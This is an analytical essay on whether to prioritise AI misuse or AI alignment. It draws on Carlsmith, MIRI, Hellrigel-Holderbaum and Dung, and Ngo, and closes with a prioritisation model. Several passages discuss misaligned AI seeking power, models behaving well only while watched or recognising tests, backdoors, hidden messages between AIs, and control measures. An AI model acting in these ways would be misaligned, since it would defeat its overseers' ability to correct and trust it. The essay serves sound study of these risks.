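In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith imagines a doomsday cult that deliberately builds an AI system to destroy the world. He doesn't count this as an AI "going rogue", because the system does what its makers intended, even though it behaves just as a rogue system might. A cult that wants everyone to die has no need to stay in control afterwards. The third step therefore holds only for people who want to enjoy what they gain, such as would-be dictators, and only for systems strong enough to take it from them.

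Without the third step, the argument depends on how likely alignment is to fail. In the earlier calculation of the chance of surviving both dangers, cutting the risk of fatal misuse by ten percentage points raises the chance of survival by only one point if misalignment has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, but by nine points if that chance is 10 per cent. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon, so it makes sense for them to give misuse little attention. People who think alignment will probably succeed don't have this reason to neglect misuse. The calculation also counts only extinction, but preventing an attack that would kill tens of millions of people is worthwhile whatever happens later.

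People also picture different systems when they make these estimates. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability and then implicitly assumes that progress mostly stops. If AI stops at the level of very talented people, misuse and misalignment can look like comparable problems. The further someone expects AI to go beyond that level, the more the outcome seems to depend on the systems' own goals.

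### Aligned AI as a remedy for misuse

If aligned systems could help to prevent misuse, solving alignment first might make the other problem easier. Carlsmith gives the clearest account of what this help would be. He says that humanity fails at the alignment problem if there is a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they are the dominant actors on the planet. He says that somebody solves the problem if they avoid this while doing three other things:

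- They build superintelligent AI agents.
- They become able to draw out the agents' main beneficial capabilities safely.
- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence.

The benefits that matter most to Carlsmith are "transition benefits", which help people manage the arrival of advanced AI. He has in mind help with making the next generation of systems safe, reducing other immediate threats to humanity's survival, improving governance and coordination, and making wise decisions about difficult ethical questions. This list includes much of what Nielsen and Bengio say is missing. Carlsmith adds that systems somewhat short of superintelligence might help enough to improve the situation radically, and he regards them as a key source of hope.

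A commenter on Nielsen's essay thought Nielsen had missed an argument for prioritising alignment. The commenter argued that the imperfect defences Nielsen favours "only buy time", while an aligned superintelligence could be more reliable than any human institution and so could provide a stable solution.

Another commenter suggested a more specific remedy, in which careful researchers might align a system to the principle that it shouldn't develop technologies faster than human institutions can cope with them. The system would have to recognise dangerous technologies in advance, but people have sometimes managed this. Physicists thought of the nuclear chain reaction well before anyone discovered fission, and biologists already expect that mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, could be very harmful. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing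 danger, so it could decline to make the discovery that Nielsen fears.

These examples show that foresight is possible, but not that it is enough. Nielsen notes that many of the scientists interested in mirror life have publicly abandoned the work. Foresight about the chain reaction, however, didn't stop governments from building the atomic bomb. Nielsen's argument about guarded models also applies, since an army or a rival company could train a system without the principle. The proposal would work if the cautious system were the only one, or if it could prevent others from building incautious ones. In either case, the cautious system would need a great deal of power.

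The help would also go to whoever controls the system. Carlsmith's definition of solving the alignment problem requires only that some people could obtain the benefits of superintelligence, not that they use it well. A totalitarian regime that used a superintelligence mostly for bad purposes could still meet that definition. The regime might get superb advice on governance and coordination, and use it to stay in power.

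A commenter on *Alignment is not all you need* turned this into an argument against worrying about who has power. If the winner of the AI race won't act in humanity's interests, nobody can make the winner share control, and if the winner will, nobody should want control to go to others who might not. The BlueDot writer replied that people can still influence who wins and how the winner will behave, but only before the race ends. The commenter agreed. But in that case, work against insider misuse has to happen before or alongside work on alignment, because the value of an aligned AI's help depends on who receives it.

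Timing is another difficulty. The BlueDot writer points out that AI may not be able to solve these problems until it is highly capable, but highly capable AI creates them. Carlsmith similarly accepts that by the time one group has solved alignment, a rogue system may already have escaped, or the group may have too little power compared with less careful rivals.

A group with enough power to stabilise the situation may also be dangerous. A participant in the discussion of Nielsen's essay argued that a superintelligence aligned with humanity as a whole would have to dissolve existing institutions, which would resist, and thought a superintelligence aligned with one state or corporation was more likely. Another participant suggested telling the system to preserve institutions, perhaps by limiting it to giving advice or to preventing disasters that threaten human survival. The reply was that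 a system that advises only the leaders of existing institutions still serves those leaders. Carlsmith himself calls some ways of stabilising the world, such as large amounts of top-down control, "quite scary".

Aligned AI is a promising remedy for misuse by outsiders, since a well-run government with superintelligent help could probably defend itself much better against terrorists and hackers. It helps against misuse by insiders only if reasonably trustworthy people are already in charge, and getting such people in charge is most of the problem.

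### Partial solutions that fail suddenly

MIRI thinks the partial solutions to alignment, which reassure those who put misuse first, show very little. A method can work on every system that people can test safely and then fail on the first one that is too dangerous to test safely.

Part of the reason is that developers don't write an AI system's goals into it. Training adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, and MIRI argues that this can produce good behaviour without producing the intended goal. It compares training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans instead acquired other goals that used to go along with doing so, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, an AI system might learn a goal that matches what its developers want in all the situations it meets during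 training, but departs from it once the system has many more options.

The usual training methods also rely on human judgement. MIRI argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback stops working when a system proposes plans or inventions that people cannot fully understand, because the raters can no longer tell good ones from bad.

MIRI then argues that many alignment problems don't appear while systems are "passively safe", meaning too weak to do catastrophic harm whatever their goals are. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give a candidate great power. Watching the candidate exercise power in a board game would teach them nothing about how the candidate would use real power, if the candidate knew they were being watched. Similarly, a system that cannot take over has reason to behave well whether or not its goals are good, so its behaviour doesn't reveal whether they are. A milder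 version of this problem already occurs in testing. Amodei reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its alignment evaluations that it was being tested.

Engineers normally deal with such uncertainty by trying something, watching it fail and improving it. MIRI objects that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone, so an alignment method has to work on the first critical try. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Steven Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions there beforehand, and the Mars Polar Lander seems to have crashed because they failed to anticipate something. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that controlling a superintelligence would be even harder, partly because AI developers lack the precise engineering that rocket scientists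 rely on.

If MIRI is right, the partial success of alignment methods is no reason to move on to misuse. That success may even be dangerous, since it makes people more willing to build the system on which the methods will fail. Most misuse is easier to recover from. When a user gets round a chatbot's safeguards, the developer can study what happened and improve the safeguards in the next version. But the worst kinds of misuse couldn't be corrected either. Nobody would be left to learn from the release of a virus that killed everyone, and people living under a permanent dictatorship couldn't undo the mistake that led to it, even if they understood it.

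A review of the same book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third is especially important for the claim about sudden failure. Developers will get some practice before the critical attempt if capabilities grow gradually and weaker systems misbehave detectably, but not if dangerous behaviour appears only once a system can overthrow humanity.

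Carlsmith is more hopeful about this period. He doesn't think one technique has to work at every level of capability, because the first safe superintelligences could help people align stronger ones or warn them not to continue. He also expects that limits on what a system can do, and rules such as a refusal to lie, will help keep it safe even if its values are not exactly right. MIRI rejects using AI to align AI because it thinks a system whose own alignment is in doubt cannot safely do such complex work.

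Two of the main arguments for putting alignment first conflict. The hope that aligned AI will help to prevent misuse is strongest if people can align systems step by step, while the argument from sudden failure assumes that they probably can't. A person can give some weight to both arguments but can't be fully confident in both.

MIRI itself wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, rather than put more people into alignment research. As a first step, governments would track the relevant hardware and confine advanced AI work to monitored sites, so that they could shut it down. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme in alignment would succeed. Whoever ran it would need to recognise the few experts who can spot a fatal flaw, among many people with strong incentives to exaggerate how promising their own proposals are. Those experts would have to be free to reject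 bad ideas, even if that initially meant rejecting every idea. MIRI thinks that there are too few such experts and that the work could take several generations.

This is a political programme, and it closely resembles the one favoured by people who put misuse first. One LessWrong commenter noticed that Nielsen and MIRI had arrived at similar positions, since both now look to institutions rather than alignment research. They still disagree about what success would achieve. According to *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 round-up of reviews, Nielsen recommended the book but objected mainly that even a controlled and compliant superintelligence would be extremely destabilising at best. MIRI would allow development to resume once scientists agreed it was safe.

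The same commenter defended alignment research by arguing that the world is unlikely to stop racing towards superintelligence. Companies in both America and China are in the race, and the commenter saw alignment research as the only organised attempt to make the result friendly to humans. AI might also greatly speed up work that would otherwise take twenty or fifty years. This argument is reasonable for people who expect the race to continue, but it depends on AI being able to do alignment research safely, which MIRI denies.

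Another reader of Nielsen's essay agreed that superintelligence would threaten humanity whether or not it escaped control, but thought that deciding what to do depended fundamentally on whether people could control it. If they can, the best strategy is to coordinate its development across companies and countries. If they can't, they should consider pausing, trying to make the system benevolent from the start, or preparing to live alongside systems that direct themselves. On this view, alignment research could be valuable even if it never produces a solution, because good evidence that control is impossible would be a strong reason not to build the system.

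## The case against choosing between them

Some people refuse to rank the two problems. One reason is that success in aligning AI may make misuse worse, so nobody can deal with one problem and then move on to the other. People would then have to decide how much of one risk to accept in exchange for less of the other. Another reason is that the dangers may be so similar, or the work on them may overlap so much, that there is nothing to rank. There would be little to decide if the same work reduced both risks.

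### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung base their dilemma on two claims: if people create misaligned AGI, it may well take control of humanity, and if they create aligned AGI, somebody may well use it to do the same.

For the misaligned case, they rely on an argument that MIRI also uses, that power and resources help with almost any goal. They answer two objections that Sharadin raised in a 2024 paper. Sharadin argued first that extreme power doesn't generally serve a goal better than moderate power. They reply that they expect developers to build systems with open-ended goals. A system can finish "have fun tonight", but "maximise pleasure" always leaves a use for more resources. Sharadin also argued that trying to disempower humanity would have drawbacks, and they reply that these would be small for a system that was superior enough.

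The other objection is that a trained system may not pursue any single goal coherently, and may instead act on habits that particular situations trigger, as people often do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that planning is so useful that AGI will probably be able to do it, and that the habits training selects for usefulness could include seeking power. They claim only that the argument for takeover risk is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence. They also concede that a misaligned system with limited goals, or one that relied on habits and didn't plan, might pose a comparatively low risk of takeover. These concessions make the dilemma less strict than it first appears.

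Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that a completely aligned AGI "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Such a system would be so capable that operators with a monopoly or near-monopoly on it might have far more power than any existing technology provides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody deserves that much trust. Giving the system to several people would not remove the danger, because any of them could try to subjugate everyone else.

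They then make Friederich's argument more precise. They define alignment as a match between a system's goals and those of some group, the alignment target. If the target is a company's board, the system gives no weight to anyone else's aims, so nothing limits how badly it may treat outsiders. The argument therefore fails if the target includes every being whose interests count morally, just as the broadest sense of "alignment" ruled out most misuse by definition.

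This reply defeats the purely conceptual argument, but it leaves open how to build such a system. The interests of everyone on Earth conflict, so the designers would need a way to weigh them, and they would have to prefer building this system to building one that served themselves. The reply also doesn't address the risk that a later operator could retrain the system to serve a narrower group.

Alignment also comes in degrees, since a system's goals can match human goals more or less closely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see an opportunity in this, because a system might be aligned enough not to take over but not controllable enough for anyone to carry out a catastrophic plan with it. But partial alignment could also combine the dangers of takeover and misuse. A system that still intended to take over might obey often enough to help with one attack, and if the system were very powerful,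 one attack might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. Suppose a government trains a system to share its goals, and the president later decides to cancel elections. A dynamically aligned system tracks changes in its target's goals, so it adopts the new one. A statically aligned system keeps its original goals, which makes it unreliable for any long plan the president forms later. Static alignment therefore makes misuse harder, but it can turn into misalignment as people's goals change, because the system would obstruct a reformer as much as a would-be dictator.

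### What alignment methods do in practice

These possibilities don't help much if the methods researchers actually use make systems easier to misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that two families of methods plausibly do.

One family of methods trains models on feedback. It includes RLHF, in which people rate the model's outputs, and constitutional AI, in which a language model rates them using written principles. Developers generally use these methods to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model a better source of hazardous information. Harmlessness training reduces this risk, but the three aims conflict, and attackers often exploit the conflicts. A model without enough training in helpfulness or honesty would arguably be much less dangerous to begin with, even without harmlessness training.

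The other family is representation engineering. Researchers train a separate classifier to recognise when a neural network's internal activity represents a concept such as honesty. They can then insert that representation into the network to make its answers more honest. The technique works equally well in reverse, so someone can use it to make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power.

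The danger a method adds depends on who can use it. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to write prompts that get around its refusals. Retraining a model on new feedback requires at least a service that lets customers adjust it. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only its designers have unless they publish the weights or somebody steals them. The designers can use every method, so misuse by designers is the most straightforward case. A government or a corporation might also coerce them into it.

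The researchers who introduced constitutional AI in 2022 recognised part of this problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that these researchers acknowledged their method makes it easier to train models that behave as their creators intend, and so also makes it easier to train harmful systems.

If AGI had a stable goal of resisting misuse, its superior abilities should usually let it succeed. But its training might not cover every kind of misuse, and customers may not want an assistant that resists their instructions. Some safety researchers also aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct a system's goals after building it. This would also let whoever is in charge redirect the system towards a catastrophe.

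Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest a second trade-off, in which making AGI less of an independent agent would reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse, because the system would no longer resist misuse on its own. They acknowledge that all this is speculative, that they examine only a few techniques, and that common practice in this young field could change within a few years.

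The evidence about the political uses of present methods is firmer. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and collect reports of their use for censorship. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model has to refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. Private owners can do something similar. Ball and Hackemann cite Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers from his company's model, Grok, after which its tone quickly changed.

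Even on the strictest definition, they count such uses as misuse if the uses violate internationally recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users. The reported cases fall far short of the global catastrophe Friederich fears, but they show insiders using alignment methods for their own ends.

### Does alignment make the world less safe overall?

Inchul Yum argued in a 2024 paper that progress on alignment is likely to reduce safety overall because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. This comes close to saying that researchers should stop improving alignment methods. In a draft reply, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini accepts that improving alignment may conflict with preventing misuse but thinks Yum weighs the benefits and harms incorrectly.

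Yum compares good outcomes of aligned AI, such as better cancer detection, with bad ones, such as cyberattacks and more surveillance. Kirk-Giannini objects that most of these would happen even without alignment. Surveillance, for example, depends on advances in computer vision, which will probably continue either way. The relevant comparison is between a world that adopts an alignment method and one in which AI research continues without it. Yum's bad outcomes also omit a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, although preventing one is the main reason to work on alignment.

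Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alignment method cuts the chance of a takeover from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. If it also raises the chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, it is still worth having, but if it raises that chance to 8 per cent, it isn't. The argument therefore needs to establish how much the method helps misusers, not just that it does, and nobody has measured this for the systems in question.

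The same test weakens the evidence about censorship. Authoritarian governments controlled newspapers, social media and search engines before chatbots existed. Without modern alignment methods, they might have used cruder filters on chatbots or banned them. Alignment research is responsible only for the extra harm they can do now, compared with those alternatives. That extra harm could still be large, because a subtle slant in a chatbot's answers is harder to notice than a blocked website.

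Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't want to abandon alignment either. They say alignment techniques might still be worth using even if they inevitably increased the risk of misuse, depending on how large that increase was compared with the reduction in misalignment risk. So the dilemma doesn't show whether misuse or alignment should come first.

### Alignment work that doesn't help misusers

Asking which problem should come first makes sense if work on each doesn't affect the other. But if some alignment work makes misuse worse, people who put alignment first also add to the problem they have postponed, and people who put misuse first have to decide whether to oppose that work as well as decline to fund it. It is more useful to ask which kinds of alignment work reduce the risk of takeover without giving misusers better tools.

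Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest two kinds of technical research that might reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. Robustness research is meant to keep a system's behaviour reliable in unfamiliar conditions, including when someone is trying to trick it. Because it aims to stabilise behaviour rather than give people new ways to change it, they see no route from it to a misuse catastrophe as direct as the one from many alignment techniques. AI control is meant to keep a system from causing harm even if it is working against its overseers. Control methods could be extended to prevent misuse by taking account of who is using which system and how.

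They also propose "worst-case AI safety", a search for methods that reduce the risk of takeover without providing fine-grained control over behaviour. One idea is to reconsider whether a system should protect its own goals. Safety researchers usually treat this tendency as dangerous, but it could hinder a thief who wanted to retrain the system. They also suggest that alignment papers include a short assessment of how malicious people could use the technique, and that safety tests cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as by ordinary users.

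However, robustness is less safe than they suggest, because it protects whatever behaviour the designers have chosen. They acknowledge that a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would be impossible to redirect. Ball and Hackemann's cases raise a further difficulty. Training a model after it has learned from its data changes it only fairly shallowly, and users can get round the changes with published attacks. That is bad when the model is refusing to explain how to make a bomb, but good when it is refusing to discuss a massacre. Research that makes one refusal harder to get round will tend to do the same for the other, so robustness may help insiders misuse a model even as it reduces misuse by outsiders.

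The case for governance is stronger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", which reduce one risk without increasing the other. Their main example is slowing the race between companies or states, because rivals in a hurry take less care over every kind of danger. They also list independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, mandatory safety cases and customer identity checks. They mostly argue that they see no reason why a measure that works against one risk should increase the other. They call this a substantive but defeasible reason, meaning new evidence could overturn it.

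People who argue against choosing between the two problems acknowledge an exception, which is whether to publish the weights of powerful models. Publishing them makes unsafe deployment and misuse by outsiders more likely, but for now it also helps independent researchers study alignment and makes power less concentrated. Either decision could reduce one danger while increasing another.

They also think that social measures have more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on who has access, what they want and who is watching them, but social measures can do little about a sufficiently powerful hostile system once it is loose. They add that institutions would also be crucial if a takeover were gradual, with competition leading people to hand over more and more control.

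### When fear of misuse drives a race

Trade-offs in effects can come from a company's strategy as well as from alignment methods. A LessWrong post, *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, describes a hypothetical head of an AI company who worries mainly about misuse and thinks the company is more ethical than its rivals. This person expects someone less scrupulous to control AGI if a rival builds it first, and so has a reason to build a defensive AGI as fast as possible and release only enough products to pay for it. But for anyone who thinks alignment is difficult and time is short, racing is one of the worst things a company can do. This conflict can follow from sincere beliefs about the world, without any hidden malice.

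The post argues that racing is an exception and that most other measures are the same for both problems. Its examples are audits, licences, closed models, control over computing power and better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

Its argument for racing is also weaker than it looks, even for someone who cares only about misuse. It works only if the company's leaders are right about their own virtue, and rival leaders may be equally sure of theirs. If they all race, they all cut corners, and someone still ends up with the power that each of them feared. To an outsider, a race among people who distrust one another doesn't obviously reduce misuse. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view that a slower race would help with both misuse and alignment.

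### Ngo's coalitions

Some people go further and reject the division between misuse and misalignment. In his talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo (2024) argues that the division becomes less useful as AI systems turn from tools into agents. Someone who misuses an agent will tell it to do something on its own, and what it does next may look the same as what a misaligned agent would do without the instruction.

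He thinks the technical work is much the same in each case, and gives three comparisons:

- Developers need to monitor AI systems for misalignment and users for misuse, and much of the same equipment will do both.
- A deceptive system may behave well until some situation prompts it to change course. A system with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in it, also changes its behaviour on a particular input. Detecting one is similar to detecting the other.
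- Misaligned systems might pass one another hidden messages that cause bad behaviour. A jailbreak is also an input that causes bad behaviour, except that a human usually writes it.

Ngo thinks that who the dangerous people or systems are often matters more for policy than whether humans or AIs made the decision. He argues that armed forces have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, although people usually discuss these weapons as a danger from terrorists and so want to restrict open models. A state that wants such weapons will have powerful AI even if open models are restricted, and everyone else might then want open models for defence.

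He therefore proposes to classify threats by "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Terrorist groups and law-breaking companies are examples. Humans or AIs might lead a coalition, or nobody might know who was in charge, but he thinks defenders could usually treat it the same way. He admits he has no clear classification of the types, but coalitions range from small to large. People who fear small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about it becoming too concentrated. He speculates that this disagreement could come to divide Democrats and Republicans, and hopes a common description of the threat would prevent AI safety from splitting along the same line.

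The proposal is useful for secret loyalties, which are hard to classify as either misuse or misalignment. An investigator who finds a model working secretly for someone can start limiting its access before learning who planted the loyalty, or whether anyone did.

Ngo's definition is less useful for prevention. A company that fears its own executives can require two people to approve any change to a model, but that rule does nothing about goals the model acquired by accident in training. Better training methods might remove those goals and leave the executives as dangerous as before. Shah and colleagues keep misuse and misalignment apart for this reason. Ngo's definition also fits some of the worst cases badly. Nielsen's cultist, for example, wants to destroy the world and may have no interest in power.

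The proposal also does not remove the need to set priorities. Someone who adopts it must still decide whether small or large coalitions deserve more attention, and the example of open models shows that a policy that helps with one can make the other worse. This choice is close to the earlier one between misuse by outsiders and misuse by insiders, though it may be a better one to argue about because it concerns policies that conflict.

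### Causes that are neither misuse nor misalignment

A post on the same forum, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to these categories for a different reason. Its author thinks most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is "structural", like climate change. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. A company that takes a known risk because its competitors are doing so fits neither category, since "misuse" suggests someone who intends harm and "accident" suggests bad luck that nobody could have foreseen.

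Commenters replied that people often get blamed for accidents, and that the basic distinction between intended and unintended disasters is sound. One commenter classified overlapping cases by what the person achieves. On this view, if someone tries to become a dictator with AI but fails to align it, the result is an accident, because their intentions make no difference to the outcome. Another noted that aligned systems could cause a disaster without any bad actor, for instance if both sides in a war used AGI and humanity died in the crossfire.

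These exchanges are partly about the meaning of "accident", but the point about causes still holds. If competition makes companies careless about both misuse and alignment, moving researchers from one to the other won't make the companies more careful. The categories can still be useful, just as a doctor who agrees that poverty causes two diseases still needs to know which one a patient has.

### Is alignment one thing to prioritise?

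"Alignment first" may not be a single option either. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the same machine-learning conference as Ball and Hackemann's, distinguish three ideals that people call alignment:

- Task reliability means that a system does what people want it to do.
- Social judiciousness means that a system, in the setting where people use it, doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society. Malicious use by powerful people is one of the ways to fail at this.
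- Takeover avoidance means that a system doesn't pursue undesirable effects in the real world.

One argument against putting either problem first is that a single piece of work can advance one ideal and set back another. A model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, which is good for society. But the same improvement may give it a better understanding of its own situation, which a misaligned model could use to deceive its overseers. Similarly, a recommendation system can be very good at getting clicks, which is a success for task reliability, while making its users addicted or more polarised.

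Jha and colleagues question whether the three ideals coincide well enough in practice. They say they have found no published argument that the ideals broadly complement one another. They grant that filtering training data and testing by independent evaluators could serve several of them, but point out that "testing" covers very different activities. An auditor who looks for demographic bias will learn little about whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

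Their own case rests on examples and definitions, and they leave the size of these conflicts to later experiments. It gives more reason to be careful with the label "alignment" than to lose hope in the work. A funder who wants to prevent a takeover should ask whether a proposed "alignment" project would help do that, since it might only make a product more reliable.

### Moving money and people

A separate objection is that the two problems compete for resources less than the question implies, because much of the work helps with both and people can't easily switch from one to the other.

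Better security helps against both misuse and misalignment. Someone who steals a model's weights gains the same power over it as its designers, and can use alignment methods to retrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the leading models already cost about $100 million to train, which makes them attractive targets, and that even the NSA and the CIA have suffered severe breaches. Stronger security also makes it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself out of the company. Monitoring and robustness research can help with both problems too. A funder can support all of this work without first deciding which danger is greater.

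Only some of the work helps with both problems, though. Studying how a model represents its goals does nothing to catch a dangerous order for synthetic DNA. Work on misalignment also overlaps much more with work on misuse by outsiders than by insiders, because insiders may control the security team and the monitoring system.

Moving people between fields is harder than moving money. An expert on DNA screening would need years to become good at studying neural networks, and vice versa. Some indirect evidence suggests that research on AI harms has already split into specialisms. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, who found that researchers in AI ethics and in AI safety mostly cite their own community. That split doesn't exactly match the one between misuse and misalignment, and citations are a better measure of what researchers read than of their skills. But the finding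 suggests that someone who changed fields would start with few contacts and unfamiliar methods.

Funders can redirect money faster than anyone can train people or build organisations to use it. If a foundation moved its whole alignment budget to misuse tomorrow, it might only raise the salaries of the few specialists available, while experienced alignment teams broke up. Grants and government budgets may also be restricted to particular purposes. A large transfer could therefore lose more progress on one problem than it gained on the other, even if the second problem was more important.

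The two fields can also grow without taking researchers from each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that AI safety accounts for no more than about 2 per cent of publications on AI. On those figures, both fields could grow several times over by attracting people from the rest of AI research.

All this makes it look unwise to move everything from one problem to the other, but very few people face that decision. A foundation with a million dollars left at the end of the year has to give it to someone. A student who hasn't yet specialised has to choose a course, and a government has limited time for legislation. Each must ask what a little more money or effort would achieve in each place they could put it. They can't avoid the question by refusing to rank the problems, since splitting the money equally also decides how much each problem gets.

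Given the objections, such people should credit a project for any protection it offers against the other danger, and count against it any help it gives to misusers. They should also consider their existing skills. A virologist and a specialist in neural networks could agree on the size of both dangers and still be right to work on different ones.

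## What a missing solution says about where effort helps most

Whether a problem already has a solution matters to a funder only because it affects how much good a little more money would do.

### The priority formula

A common way to compare problems in these terms comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, turns the three usual considerations into quantities:

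- Importance is the good that people do for each percentage of the problem they solve.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem they solve for each percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra unit provides. If 100 people already work on a problem, one more is an increase of 1 per cent. If 1,000 people do, it is an increase of 0.1 per cent.

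Multiplying them gives:

good done / extra unit = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The middle quantities cancel, leaving the good done per extra unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of one person's work.

Because the terms cancel, the formula is true of any problem by definition. It is useful only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and tractability often isn't. To estimate tractability, 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem people would solve if they doubled their direct effort. When a problem needs new techniques and so can't be judged from past work, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally informed by a survey of experts. Most problems without known solutions are of this kind.

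### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to support such judgements with mathematics in a series of posts for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research group. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), he considers problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that a fixed amount of work solves each problem completely and that any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is for problems that people need to solve only once, mainly research questions, though he thinks some political campaigns may qualify.

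Someone who knows this little about a problem's difficulty might reasonably use a log-uniform distribution, which treats every order of magnitude as equally likely up to some maximum *D*. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 units of work as between 1,000 and 10,000. Each doubling of the total work adds the same chance of success, so each unit adds less than the one before.

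Now suppose people have done *R* units of work without success. Let *x* be the lowest difficulty that seemed possible at the start, and let ln stand for the natural logarithm. Before anyone began, the chance that unit *R* + 1 would be the one to solve the problem was about 1/(*R* ln(*D*/*x*)). The chance that the first *R* units would all fail was ln(*D*/*R*)/ln(*D*/*x*). Dividing one by the other gives the chance that the next unit succeeds, given the failures so far:

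1 / (*R* ln(*D*/*R*))

The starting point *x* has dropped out. The remaining terms resemble two parts of the priority formula, with 1/*R* for neglectedness and 1/ln(*D*/*R*) for tractability. Cotton-Barratt noticed the resemblance in a sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. He hadn't set out to reproduce the informal framework and took the match as some evidence in its favour. He also concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, because logarithms change slowly. If *R* is 100, raising *D* from 100,000 to 100 million only halves the chance that the next unit succeeds.

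The model implies that another $100 might complete a fusion reactor today, which nobody believes. Cotton-Barratt answers that extra work now usually matters by bringing the solution forward. If others would have solved the problem in a year when they were doing 100 units of work, one extra unit today brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days. If they would have been doing 2,000 units a year, it brings the solution forward by less than four and a half hours. This makes Nielsen's point about market-supplied safety more exact. If companies are about to spend far more on alignment, an extra researcher today brings the solution forward by less.

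### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have done 100 units of work on misuse and 1,000 on alignment without solving either. Solving misuse would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and solving alignment would lower it by 10. Either problem could take up to 100,000 units of work to solve.

| | Misuse | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that a solution would remove | 5 points | 10 points |
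| Work so far (*R*) | 100 | 1,000 |
| ln(*D*/*R*) | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Chance that the next unit solves it | 0.00145 | 0.00022 |
| Expected fall in risk from the next unit | 0.0072 points | 0.0022 points |

If both problems can certainly be solved, the next unit of work does 3.3 times as much good on misuse as on alignment. In this example, alignment is twice as important and somewhat more tractable, since 1/4.6 is larger than 1/6.9. Misuse leads only because it has had a tenth as much work as alignment. Its lack of a solution doesn't add to its lead, because alignment has no complete solution either.

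The result therefore depends heavily on how much work people have already done on misuse. 80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort on a problem from indirect effort by people working on something else. For example, few people study the causes of ageing directly, but most progress on ageing has probably come from other biomedical research. Police forces, public health agencies and computer security firms also help prevent misuse, even if they never think about AI. If their work brings total effort on misuse above about 420 units, alignment ranks higher. A funder can instead count only direct effort, as 80,000 Hours usually does, but must then give misuse a lower tractability score, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

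A lead of 3.3 to 1 is also small for estimates as rough as these. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a comparison when one problem scores about a hundred times better than another, and it treats differences of up to about thirtyfold as close. Its suggested scores for how well a person's skills suit a field span a factor of a hundred, so skills could easily outweigh this lead.

The example also assumes that progress on alignment does not affect the risk of misuse, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give reasons to doubt. If solving alignment added 3 points to the risk of misuse, it would reduce overall risk by only 7 points, and the lead would grow to nearly 5 to 1.

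### Neglected or insoluble

Misuse may have no solution. If *q* is the probability that it has one, the expected benefit of the next unit of effort on misuse falls from 0.0072 points to *q* times that amount. That unit then does more good on misuse than on alignment only if *q* is greater than 0.30. If *q* is 0.20, it does 1.5 times as much good on alignment as on misuse.

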